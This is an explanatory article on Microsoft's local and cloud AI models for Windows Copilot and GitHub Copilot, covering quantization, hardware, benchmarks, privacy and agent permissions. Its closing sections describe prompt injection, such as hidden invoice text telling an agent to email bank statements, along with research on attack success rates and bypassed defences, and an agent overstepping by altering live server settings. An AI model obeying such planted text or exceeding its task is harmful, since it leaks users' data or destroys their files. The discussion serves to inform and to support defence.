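On individual plans, including the paid ones, GitHub may also train its models on the prompts, answers and code it receives unless the user opts out. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. It isn't clear whether GitHub collects the text of requests that the on-device model handles. Since users of that model have to be signed in, those on individual plans would be wise to opt out if their code is confidential.

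The agent can also send data out. Even when it uses a local model, it might run a command that downloads a software package or uploads the finished fix to a shared project. These commands can use the internet unless the sandbox or another control stops them.

### What administrators can restrict

Companies can limit which models their programmers use. GitHub (2026) said in April that Auto follows administrators' model settings. Local routing didn't exist then, but the same rule presumably applies to the on-device model. In VS Code, administrators can use a policy to control whether people can add their own models, including those in Ollama (GitHub, 2026). Administrators can also connect an outside provider's model for the whole company, and it then appears in the command-line tool's menu, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports enterprise bring your own key (BYOK) models* (2026).

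Users can probably avoid these settings by not signing in, because the policies are attached to a company account and the command-line tool works with a user's own model and no GitHub account. To prevent that, a company would have to control what people install on their PCs.

Administrators can also require the sandbox and set rules that developers can't weaken. These rules can block an agent's commands from using the internet, the local network or the developer's saved GitHub credentials. But they apply to the tools an agent uses, not to the connection between GitHub Copilot and its model, so Auto could still send a file's contents to a cloud model even if every command is blocked from going online. To keep code on the PC, a company must also rule out cloud models or block that connection with a firewall.

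## Which models can run on the PC, and on which PCs?

A local model has to fit into the PC's memory and generate text fast enough to be useful. MAI Code 1.1 Flash, Microsoft's main local model for GitHub Copilot, is so large that only the best-equipped of the new Nvidia PCs can run it comfortably. Most other Copilot+ PCs can run only much smaller models.

### Fitting 137 billion parameters into a laptop

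A model's parameters are the numbers it has learned in training. MAI Code 1.1 Flash has 137 billion of them, 송 reports. The cloud version stores each one in 16 bits, while the version for PCs uses about three. Engineers call this compression quantization. The memory the parameters need is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, 137 billion parameters take up 274 GB, more than any laptop can hold. At three bits each, they take up about 51 GB. Microsoft's *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) gives similar figures of 276 GB before compression and 53 GB after it, a reduction of about 80 percent.

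Three bits can represent only eight values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Quantization software usually limits the loss of precision by dividing the parameters into small groups and giving each group its own scale. In a group that runs from −0.4 to 0.3, for example, the eight values could be −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.3. A parameter of 0.17 would round to 0.2.

The scales also take up space, and Microsoft stores some parts of the model more precisely than others. According to 송, the average is about 3.3 bits per parameter. At that average, the file would be 56.5 GB, slightly more than the reported 53 GB. The two figures agree if Microsoft measured the file in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than ordinary ones.

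This rounding is risky for a coding model because, as Microsoft points out, a small error in code can produce a wrong variable name, a syntax error or a broken command to a tool. Microsoft therefore argues that a compressed model should be judged by how many tasks it completes as well as how much memory it saves.

MAI Code 1.1 Flash needs memory for its context as well as its parameters. The context can hold up to 256,000 tokens, including the conversation, the files the agent has read and the results of its commands. The model's cache stores intermediate results for each token. With a full context, peak memory use reaches 75.5 GB, which is 22.5 GB more than the parameters alone. If the cache accounts for all of the difference, each token takes up nearly 90 kilobytes.

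Windows, the code editor and the browser also need memory. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) recommends a device with more than 120 GB of memory for the best performance. Among the new Nvidia laptops, the 128 GB models meet that recommendation.

Loading the model's 53 GB of parameters on a PC with 64 GB of memory would leave only 11 GB for everything else. GitHub Copilot's desktop app might not load the model at all, because its limit of 80 percent of the available memory would allow at most 51 GB on such a machine.

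### Why such a large model can still be fast

MAI Code 1.1 Flash is a "mixture of experts" model. Its parameters are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small part of the model selects a few of them for each token. Only 6.8 billion parameters, about 5 percent of the total, are active at a time.

All 137 billion parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts. Loading them from the PC's drive as needed would be too slow. The active parameters take up about 2.8 GB at 3.3 bits each, so a fast drive that reads 7 GB per second would need 0.4 seconds to load them for each token, limiting the model to at most two or three tokens per second.

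Memory is much faster than a drive, but its speed still limits how quickly a model can write. For every new token, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory. This gives a rough upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active parameters

Bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives 273 GB per second for the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer with a closely related chip. If the RTX Spark chip in the new Windows PCs has the same bandwidth, the limit is 273 ÷ 2.8, or about 97 tokens per second. A model that used all 137 billion parameters for every token would be limited to about five tokens per second.

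Microsoft's measurements are well below that limit. Vijayan reports a median of 51 tokens per second with 120,000 tokens of input, in the middle of the 40 to 63 range that IT之家 reported in October. Some slowdown is expected, since the chip also has to read the cache, which grows with the conversation.

The estimate is also uncertain because Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 138 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones, instead of 137 billion and 6.8 billion. The difference in the total hardly matters, but with 5 billion active parameters the limit would be about 132 tokens per second. Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained the discrepancy, but it may have counted some shared parts of the model differently.

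Microsoft also uses speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens per pass through its parameters, so in principle it can exceed the limit. The speedup is smaller when the predictions are poor or when the tokens need different experts.

An independent test suggests how much the number of active parameters affects speed. The technology site StorageReview ran Qwen3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on several small computers, including an ASUS machine with an RTX Spark chip. The fastest for a single user, a Corsair machine, wrote 19.8 tokens per second, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). The ASUS machine was slower than this, and therefore much slower than Microsoft's figure for a model five times as large.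 This is probably because Qwen uses all its parameters for every token, though the two tests also had different set-ups.

The ASUS machine did better with eight requests at once, leading with a total of 40 tokens per second. Each time a chip reads parameters from memory, it can use them for several requests. The higher total would help a programmer who runs several agents in parallel, but each request still gets only about five tokens per second.

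How long a task takes also depends on how much the model writes. The model card lists an average of 8,600 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software problems, and 17,000 on TerminalBench 2.1. At 51 tokens per second, the writing alone would take nearly three minutes for an average software problem and more than five and a half for an average terminal task. Reading files and running tests would add to that. Microsoft's model is relatively concise, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, used 20,900 tokens per software problem in the same tests.

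### Did the compressed version beat the original?

Microsoft's announcement calls the compressed model's coding performance "comparable" to the original's. In the scores 송 reports, the local version surprisingly did better than the cloud version on terminal tasks. The model card lists the same cloud scores and adds results for other small models.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.1 |
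|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash, cloud version | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash, local version | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| MAI Code 1 Flash, its predecessor | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT OSS 120B, compressed | 32.0% | 23.6% |

The report is accurate, but the local version's three-task lead could easily be luck. It solved 59 of the 89 tasks, and the cloud version solved 56. If a model has about a 65 percent chance of solving each task, its total will typically vary by four or five tasks from one run to the next.

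Quantization discards information, so it is unlikely to have made the model better at using a terminal. The local version's lower score on SWE-Bench Verified is less surprising, but the difference is only nine problems out of 500, which is also within normal variation. Together, the two results suggest that quantization did little damage to the model's coding, though they can't rule out a loss of a few points.

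Microsoft may not have tested the two versions in the same way either. It tested the local version on 5 October. The cloud version's scores match those on the model card, which gives the model's release date as 11 August and describes tests in GitHub Copilot's own software for VS Code. It isn't clear whether Microsoft used that software to test the local version.

Microsoft chose GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the local competitor to MAI Code 1.1 Flash. GPT OSS has a similar number of parameters but scored less than half as high on both benchmarks. The comparison is weak because OpenAI released GPT OSS in August 2025, and Microsoft tested a compressed copy made by another company, Unsloth. A comparison with newer open models would be more useful to someone choosing what to run at home.

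Microsoft has newer coding models in the cloud. GadgetBond's *Microsoft launches MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) reported their launch in November. Microsoft's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* recommends the smaller model for large volumes of routine coding and claims it performs 12 percent better than Claude Haiku 5.5 at a fifth of the cost. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced a PC version of either, so GitHub Copilot's local model is now a generation behind.

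### Nemotron, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Aion models

Microsoft also plans to offer a compressed version of Nvidia's Nemotron, with over 70 billion parameters at two bits each. Millward reports that it needs just over 20 GB of memory. Exactly 70 billion parameters at two bits would take 17.5 GB, and the scales and any parts stored at higher precision could account for the rest. Two bits allow only four values per parameter, so the rounding is much coarser than at three bits. The low memory use is impressive, but without benchmark scores for the compressed version, we can't tell much about its quality.

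DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, is the largest that Microsoft has named for RTX Spark PCs. It would need 142 GB of memory at four bits per parameter, which is more than even a 128 GB machine has. It would need about 107 GB at three bits and 71 GB at two. Microsoft will probably have to compress it more heavily than its own coding model to leave enough memory for Windows and the cache.

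Microsoft built its Aion 1.0 models for more ordinary PCs. Its *Build 2026* (2026), published in June, introduced two of them. Aion 1.0 Instruct handles everyday text tasks, such as summarizing or rewriting a paragraph, and is smaller and faster than the language model already in Windows. Microsoft planned to let developers download it and use it in their own software.

Aion 1.0 Plan has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft designed it for agents, so it can work out what a user wants, call tools, manage files and direct other agents. At four bits per parameter, it would take up about 7 GB, although Microsoft doesn't specify in its announcement how the model stores them. Its context is limited to 32,000 tokens, an eighth of MAI Code 1.1 Flash's. That may be enough to sort a folder of invoices by name, but an agent that has to read them all could exceed that limit.

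These abilities resemble what Microsoft has promised for Copilot. Aion 1.0 Plan would be an obvious choice for Copilot's local work on PCs that can't run a larger model, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed that Copilot will use it.

### The software that runs the models

A model file is only data, so the PC needs a program to load it and do the calculations. Windows ML is Microsoft's general system for this. It lets developers use one set of tools for PCs with different processors, graphics chips and NPUs, instead of writing separate versions for each manufacturer.

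Microsoft used llama.cpp for its large coding model, and GitHub Copilot's desktop app combines llama.cpp with Windows ML. This should make it easier to bring other models to Windows, since developers often publish compressed models in llama.cpp's file format.

Windows also includes AI functions that apps can use without supplying their own models. These used to depend mainly on the NPU. In June, Microsoft began extending some of them to other chips. For example, the language model built into Windows can run on a capable graphics card, and video enhancement can run on an ordinary processor. A PC without an NPU can therefore do some AI work locally, but a large model still needs just as much memory.

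### Which PC can run which model?

A Copilot+ PC needs at least 16 GB of memory and an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations per second. If Windows and the user's apps take up half of that memory, the other 8 GB could hold at most 16 billion parameters at four bits, so even Aion 1.0 Plan would be a tight fit.

The new Nvidia laptops are also Copilot+ PCs, but they have a much more powerful graphics chip and up to 128 GB of "unified" memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. In a PC with a separate graphics card, a model normally runs at full speed only if it fits into the card's own memory, which is often much smaller.

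Not every RTX Spark PC can run the large models. The base version of the Surface Laptop Ultra has only 24 GB of memory (Barr, 2026, *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*). It can't load Microsoft's coding model, and Nemotron would leave less than 4 GB for Windows and everything else. Both models need a version with more memory.

The most powerful of these PCs are deskside computers built around Nvidia's DGX Station. Microsoft promises that they can run models with up to 1 trillion parameters. A model of that size would take up 500 GB at four bits per parameter.

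This table applies the memory arithmetic to each type of PC:

| Type of PC | Memory | Models that should fit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot+ PC without RTX Spark | 16 GB or more, up to 64 GB on some models | Aion 1.0 Instruct; probably Aion 1.0 Plan |
| RTX Spark laptop, base version | 24 GB | Both Aion models |
| RTX Spark laptop, middle version | 64 GB | Nemotron at two bits |
| RTX Spark laptop or desktop, top version | 128 GB | MAI Code 1.1 Flash; DeepSeek V4 Flash if heavily compressed |
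| DGX Station | Hundreds of gigabytes | Models with up to 1 trillion parameters |

Most existing Copilot+ PCs can't run the large coding model because they don't have enough memory. The 2024 Surface Laptop, one of the first Copilot+ PCs, has at most 64 GB, according to *Microsoft Surface Laptop 7th Edition 15 (2024) Laptop Review* (2024). Even that version would have trouble holding the model, and many people bought one with much less memory.

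The software is another obstacle. Microsoft's tests used a version of llama.cpp for Nvidia chips, and GitHub Copilot's on-device option is aimed at RTX Spark PCs. An NPU doesn't help here, however fast it is. People can download MAI Code 1.1 Flash, so the owner of another computer with 128 GB could try to run it but couldn't expect the speeds Microsoft measured.

### Do the new laptops offer "last year's frontier"?

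Microsoft's claim that RTX Spark PCs provide last year's frontier capabilities is hard to verify because Microsoft doesn't name a model or a test. The coding scores support the weaker claim that a laptop can now match a good cloud model from a year ago at some programming tasks. MAI Code 1.1 Flash did slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, even in its compressed form, and much better on TerminalBench. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025.

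But Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main models and was never its strongest, and GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model. Microsoft's published comparisons don't include the largest models of late 2025, which would be a better test of the claim. Those models were also good at many things besides coding, whereas Microsoft built this one mainly for programmers and lists English as its only supported language. On one of three web-development tests, the cloud version scored 11.5 percent, below Haiku 4.5's 13.7 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash might come closer to last year's frontier, but heavy compression could reduce its advantage.

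Reviewers were mostly impressed by the hardware's local AI. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* and TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* both praised it. Results for general computing were more mixed. Hellard (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*, found the laptop powerful when a program could divide its work among many processor cores, but weak when the program had to rely on one.

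Apple's best laptops are still ahead in several respects. Barr found that a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip had more raw processing and graphics power. Hardawar (2026), in *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, called Microsoft's laptop the most powerful Surface yet but judged that it lags behind Apple. Microsoft, however, claims that RTX Spark PCs produce the first token of an answer about twice as fast as Apple's M5 Pro, generate images four times as fast, and generate videos six times as fast.

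Both can be true, partly because Microsoft chose the M5 Pro, which is less powerful than the M5 Max. Microsoft's three measures also depend heavily on how fast a chip can calculate. Once a language model starts generating text, memory bandwidth usually matters more. Aleinikov gives 614 GB per second for the Apple chip in his comparison, more than twice the DGX Spark's 273. An RTX Spark laptop might therefore start answering sooner than a top MacBook but take longer to finish a long answer.

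Running a large model also makes noise. The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review*, based on a pre-release version, compared the laptop at full load to a portable fan on its highest setting. Microsoft told the site that it had never put bigger fans in a Surface. Tom's Hardware still complained of "lots of fan noise" from the finished product in its *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*.

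Reviewers disagreed about the battery. Barr found it could last a working day and the laptop stayed fast when unplugged. Hellard called the battery life mediocre, Tom's Hardware thought it could be better, and TechRadar found it drastically shorter than the MacBook Pro's. Different workloads, or different expectations of an expensive laptop, may explain some of the disagreement.

Microsoft's battery figure isn't much help to someone who wants to run agents. According to Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra*, the company measured it by playing a video at moderate brightness until the battery was empty, which is much easier work for the chip than running a large language model. Anyone who wants an agent to code for hours should keep the laptop plugged in, or consider the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a desktop with the same 128 GB of memory.

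## What will Copilot read on the PC, and where does that data go?

Copilot, the general assistant, will read material more personal than a programmer's code. Microsoft promises in its October post, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, that Copilot will use "local context from your PC" if the user permits it. On Copilot+ PCs, this means files and recent activity. For example, Copilot can refer to a half-written report on the PC without the user pasting it in, according to *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026).

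Microsoft has published little about how this will work. Its *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* page links to five documents, which cover the overall plan, the new devices, MXC, GitHub Copilot and the local coding model. None focuses on how Copilot collects or stores activity. The best guide is what Microsoft has already built for Copilot.

### What "recent activity" could mean

The phrase could refer to a list of recently opened files or to a record of everything that appeared on the screen. Chen doesn't define it, and neither does Nová in the Czech trade press report *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*.

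The existing Copilot app suggests that Copilot will read fairly little on the PC. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a home page for the app that shows recent apps, files and conversations. Copilot finds the files through the standard "Recent" folder in Windows, which other programs can also use. The folder contains shortcuts, which show which files someone opened but not their contents. Microsoft added that Copilot doesn't scan the whole system or upload anything automatically.

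The same update let Copilot search files by meaning on Copilot+ PCs. Windows keeps an index of file names, properties and text so that it doesn't have to open every file for each search. Copilot+ PCs add a semantic index, which can find a résumé when the user types "find my cv".

Recall, the Windows feature that saves searchable screenshots, would give Copilot much more information about what the user does on the PC. Microsoft doesn't seem to have said whether Copilot will use it. The company could also create a new record of the user's activity just for Copilot.

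| Possible source | What it contains | Main protection | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recent" folder | Shortcuts to files the user has opened | Account permissions and drive encryption | Turn off recent files in the Start settings |
| Windows search index | File names, properties and text, plus data for semantic search on Copilot+ PCs | Account permissions and drive encryption | Exclude folders in the search settings |
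| Recall | Screenshots and the text in them | Its own encryption, which the user unlocks by signing in | Leave it off, or stop saving and delete snapshots in its settings |
| A new store for Copilot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Drive encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop as long as the thief can't sign in. It doesn't protect them from malicious software that runs while the owner is using the PC, because Windows has already unlocked the drive.

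The "Recent" folder and the search index are the most likely sources, since Copilot already uses them. But they may not be enough for Microsoft's plans. Anderson (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do*, writes that Copilot will use files and activity to get a sense of what the user is working on. Recall could show that someone spent Tuesday comparing mortgages in a browser, which a list of files wouldn't.

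If Copilot uses Recall, Microsoft will have to explain how that fits with its assurance that Recall's snapshots stay on the PC. A cloud model can't answer a question about a snapshot without receiving at least some of its contents.

### Following one request from search to answer

Suppose someone asks, "How much did I spend on restaurants last month, according to the budget I edited last week?" Copilot has to search for the file, choose the relevant parts and send them to a model, but only the search has to happen on the PC.

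Before Copilot can search, a model has to work out that "the budget I edited last week" means a file with a certain subject and date. If that model runs in the cloud, the question leaves the PC before the search begins. This is a realistic possibility, since Nová notes that most uses of Copilot still depend on the cloud.

The search can then filter files by date and compare their contents with the request. In a typical semantic search, a small model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by the angle between them:

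similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of list A × length of list B)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the request is (0.9, 0.1), a file called "household spending" is (0.8, 0.2) and a recipe is (0.1, 0.9). The request's similarity is 0.99 to the spending file and 0.22 to the recipe, so the spending file ranks first even though its name doesn't include the word "budget". A PC can do this without a connection.

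Copilot can find a file without reading it. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) described a Copilot search box on the taskbar that finds apps, files and settings through existing Windows functions and "does not grant Copilot access to your content". The Copilot app has also had separate settings for searching files and reading them. A user who allows only searching would get a link to the spreadsheet but would have to add up the restaurant bills themselves.

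If the user allows Copilot to read a file, the software opens it and decides whether to pass the model the whole file or only some extracts. Three 400-token extracts from a 20,000-token report, for example, would total 1,200 tokens, or 6 percent of the text. Passing extracts takes less computation and exposes less of the file, but the software picks them for their relevance to the question, so if someone asks about a medical diagnosis, the extracts will probably include it.

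The extracts and the question then go to a model. If the model runs on the PC, the extracts can stay there, but if it runs in the cloud, Microsoft's servers receive the restaurant bills even though the search was local.

Microsoft gave a similar example in November 2025, when it previewed a tool that lets agents search and manage local files. Claude could use this tool to find meeting notes on a PC and summarize them. Windows searches the files, but Claude's models run in data centres, so the text of the notes has to be sent there.

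The list of search results can also be revealing. A cloud model that picks the right file from ten candidates needs their names, and a name like "divorce settlement draft" reveals a lot by itself.

A follow-up question can also send data from the PC to the cloud because, as with GitHub Copilot, the earlier conversation can be sent along with it. If a local model adds up the restaurant bills and the user then asks for a detailed savings plan, Copilot might send the bills to the cloud with the harder question. Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained whether Copilot will remove such extracts, ask for permission again or keep the whole conversation on the PC.

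### What the user agrees to

Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Copilot, said Copilot would always need permission, Nová reports. An experimental feature called PC insights, which answers questions about a PC and its files, gives an idea of what this could look like.

According to Microsoft's *Use the Copilot on Windows app to get PC insights*, Copilot identifies the information it needs, requests access and retrieves only that information. Users can allow access for the session, always allow it for similar requests, or decline. A session lasts until the PC restarts or the app stops, which could be weeks on a laptop that its owner never shuts down. Users can withdraw permission in Copilot's settings.

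These are reasonable controls, but they depend on people paying attention. Someone who gets the same question ten times a day may well choose "always allow". Microsoft also doesn't define what counts as a "similar" request. Permission for Copilot to check the size of the Downloads folder shouldn't extend to reading the bank statements in it.

The support page also doesn't state whether PC insights sends what it finds to a cloud model. For the October features, a more useful prompt would name the file and show where the model runs. Many people would let a local model read their tax return but refuse to send it to a data centre.

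Microsoft promises not to store personal files from PC insights or train models on them, but it may train on prompts and responses, depending on the user's settings. Windows Latest's *Copilot for Windows 11* (2026) reports the same distinction in a rather sceptical tone. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because an answer about a file usually repeats something from it. For example, the response "You spent $412 on restaurants" includes a number from the user's spreadsheet. Anyone who wants to keep such details out of training would also need to turn off the setting that allows training on prompts and responses.

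Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies' documents and email, poses an additional problem. Chen points out that it often has the same access rights as the employee using it. If a company has accidentally given everyone access to a salary file, Copilot can find it for anyone who asks. PC insights avoids some of this risk by excluding work email, chats and documents in a company's Microsoft 365 storage. Microsoft hasn't made clear whether the October features will also exclude them.

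The November 2025 preview for agents was stricter in some ways. Microsoft kept these features off by default, required consent the first time an agent requested files, and gave each agent its own settings page for file access. Asking only the first time is convenient, but a user who agrees to a search for holiday photos may have forgotten by the time the agent reads something else months later.

### How Microsoft repaired Recall

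Recall shows what can go wrong when a PC collects a lot of data in one place. Microsoft designed the feature to take a screenshot every few seconds as the screen changed and originally planned to turn it on by default.

Security researchers tried Recall before its launch. Kevin Beaumont found that it kept the text in an ordinary database, protected by little more than drive encryption and account permissions. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool called TotalRecall that copied the database and screenshots. Malicious software could have done the same and stolen months of someone's messages and browsing at once, even though all the processing was local.

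In June 2024, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and withdrew it from the launch, then rebuilt its storage. Recall now encrypts its snapshots and handles the keys in an enclave, a part of memory that even Windows administrators can't read. The PC's security chip protects the keys, and users must verify their identity through Windows Hello, usually with their face or a fingerprint, before they can see the snapshots. Microsoft also added a filter for passwords and card numbers and let people remove Recall. The general release began in April 2025.

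This is a much better design, but the filter can miss things. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware found that a test version saved a credit card number typed into Notepad. Recall can also save what other people send to a user, so the messaging app Signal started blocking screenshots of its Windows version in 2025.

Hagenah published a new version of his tool in April 2026. It waits until the user has opened Recall and signed in, then takes the data from the less protected program that displays it, without breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that this didn't breach a security boundary. That position is defensible, since software running under a user's account can generally read what the user can, but malware on an infected PC could still take Recall data this way.

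The same weakness would matter if Copilot used Recall. Copilot would need the decrypted text to answer a question, so the text would have to leave the enclave. Encryption would still protect the rest of the store, as long as Copilot could request only a few snapshots at a time.

### Does local processing protect privacy?

Quickenden (2026) argues in *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence* that hybrid intelligence addresses long-standing worries about cloud AI, such as whether companies can follow data protection rules and keep data in a given country. Small, private tasks like summarizing a local document can run on the PC. If the text never leaves the PC, a cloud provider can't lose it in a breach, keep it longer than promised or hand it over to a court.

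The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in 2024 because it feared that Copilot would send House data to cloud services it hadn't approved. The House changed course in 2025, but other organizations with confidential data have similar concerns. A model that runs entirely on the PC would address many of those concerns.

Quickenden mentions a demonstration in which Microsoft's large coding model ran on an expensive PC in airplane mode. This doesn't show that Copilot will also handle personal documents offline.

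Nová reports that Copilot will use local models where cost or privacy matters more and keep sending harder requests to the cloud. These two rules conflict when a request is both hard and private. For example, comparing two versions of an employment contract may be too difficult for a small model, but many people wouldn't want to upload the contract. Microsoft doesn't seem to have explained which rule Copilot will follow in such cases, or how it will recognize that a document is private.

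Where the data goes may depend on how much the PC cost. Copilot would probably have to send more of its work to the cloud from a basic Copilot+ PC than from a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The owner of the cheaper PC may have to choose between privacy and a useful answer, unless Copilot has a setting that forbids cloud models.

The main argument against the plan is that local processing makes it easier to justify collecting more data. Few people would let Microsoft upload a record of everything they do on a PC, but more might accept the same record if it stayed on their own drive. Malicious software could still steal that record, and a controlling partner who knows the PIN could read it. Local processing reduces the risk from the cloud provider but not these other risks. The best protection against them is to collect less data and delete it sooner.

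For this reason, Copilot would be safer if it searched existing files when the user asks instead of building a new history of their activity. The files are already on the PC, so searching them adds little for a thief to find, while a new history would add a lot even if Copilot never sent any of it to the cloud.

Some early reactions to the plan were hostile. The headline of *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*, an article on a French site for developers, describes system administrators as angry about Copilot's access to the file system. PC Gamer's *Apparently Windows 11 becoming agentic AI means letting the bots rummage through* had already expressed some unease about an earlier version. The analysts Nová cites are calmer and expect companies to accept searching and summarizing fairly soon, as long as they can control permissions and keep a record of what agents access.

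It isn't clear whether any data protection regulator has looked into the October plan. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office contacted Microsoft about Recall within days of its announcement in 2024, but Recall's design was already specific enough to criticize. To assess Copilot, regulators would first need to know what Microsoft means by "recent activity".

### Apple's cloud, which outsiders can inspect

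Apple also runs some AI requests on the user's device and sends others to data centres. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute to handle the requests sent to data centres. Apple promises that these servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that not even its own staff can see it.

Many companies make promises like these, but Apple lets outsiders check much of the system behind them. It publishes the software that runs on the servers and records each version in a public log. Before an iPhone or Mac sends a request, it encrypts the data so that only servers running a version in the log can read it. If Apple secretly installed software that saved people's requests, their devices should not send requests to those servers. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac to look for flaws, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious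 ones.

This still requires trust, because researchers can't examine every server and they rely on Apple's chips to report accurately which software is running. But they can test specific claims about what happens to the data after it leaves the device.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have promised anything comparable for Copilot, although Azure, its cloud business, sells "confidential computing", which uses some of the same techniques. Without such a system, people who let Copilot send extracts to the cloud have to rely mainly on Microsoft's privacy terms and the law, because they can't check what a Microsoft server does with the extracts, even though they can test whether a local search works with the Wi-Fi off.

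## What will Copilot do on the user's behalf, and what limits it?

Microsoft wants Copilot to change things on the PC as well as read them. On Copilot+ PCs, it will sort files, check the device's diagnostics, fix problems and carry out longer workflows. A mistaken action can delete a file or break a network connection, which is more serious than a wrong answer that may only waste someone's time.

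### The promised actions

Sorting files could mean moving a year's receipts from the Downloads folder into monthly folders. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows Copilot Actions begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025) gives similar examples for Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that let Copilot operate other programs on the PC. They include sorting holiday photos, converting files and extracting information from a PDF.

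In November 2026, Microsoft showed a video of Copilot troubleshooting a PC. Endicott (2026), in *Copilot is about to become Windows 11’s AI tech support*, liked the idea of asking Copilot what is wrong instead of searching support forums. Allan (2026), in *Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?*, reported that some reactions were less friendly.

Checking a PC is much safer than repairing it. If Outlook.com won't load, Copilot might read the network settings, test the connection and conclude that the user's VPN, a program that redirects internet traffic, is blocking the site. These steps leave the PC unchanged, whereas turning off the VPN changes how it connects and, on a work laptop, could cut the user off from their employer's files.

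Microsoft also promises new ways to act directly from Windows Search on the taskbar. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* lists these under everyday improvements to Windows, separately from Copilot, so some may be ordinary shortcuts that don't involve an AI model. Millward reports that the optional link between Copilot and Search is due in only some markets at first.

### When Copilot has to ask

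Microsoft promises that Copilot will act only with the user's permission, but it hasn't said whether that means permission for a whole task or for each step. The rules for Copilot Actions are the best guide so far. Users had to turn the feature on and approve sensitive steps, and they could watch it work and pause it, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Makes Every Windows 11 PC an AI Copilot Hub*. They could also take over at any time and review what Copilot had done.

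Microsoft's general guidance for agents, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, is looser. It says only that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions", which seems to let each developer decide whether to require it.

A lot depends on which actions count as sensitive. Most people would want Copilot to ask before it deletes a file, sends an email or spends money. Moving one file is harmless, but moving 400 into the wrong folders could take an evening to undo. Copilot could show the whole plan and ask for approval once, before it moves anything, then offer a way to reverse the changes afterwards.

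### Mistakes with the user's own access rights

Like other software that runs under the user's account, an agent can normally open, change or delete anything the user can, including files unrelated to the task.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's post on the release of MXC, describes such a mistake. A programmer asks an agent to update a website, and the agent decides that the fastest way is to change the live server's settings, which may break the site. The step can look reasonable to the agent even though the programmer never meant to allow it. At home, the equivalent might be an agent that frees up disk space by deleting "duplicate" photos, some of which are the only edited copies.

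Even a very accurate agent will make mistakes in a large job. If Copilot sorts 1,000 files and gets 99.5 percent right, five end up in the wrong place, and the user doesn't know which ones.

Microsoft warned that Copilot Actions "may make mistakes" and asked people to monitor its work closely. Close monitoring was sensible for an experiment, but it removes much of the benefit, since someone who watches every step could often do the job themselves.

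### Prompt injection

Someone else can also cause an agent to do harm through prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a file or web page for instructions from its user. This works because a language model receives the user's request and that text as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train the model to obey only the user, but the model can still confuse one part with another.

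For example, a user might ask Copilot to summarize an invoice that contains an instruction, in tiny white text, to email the user's bank statements to a stranger. The user sees an ordinary invoice, but the model also reads the hidden instruction.

Microsoft warned in 2025, on its support page for experimental agentic features, that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware.

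In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work. They built working copies of a discussion forum and a code-hosting site, gave AI agents ordinary tasks on them, and planted malicious instructions where any outsider could write, such as in a forum post. Depending on the agent, between 16 and 86 percent of the attacks made it start following the planted instructions, but at most 17 percent achieved the attacker's goal. The agents often failed because they weren't good enough at the attacker's task. Better agents could therefore be more dangerous, unless they also become better at ignoring such instructions.

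Defences can look stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' tests, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

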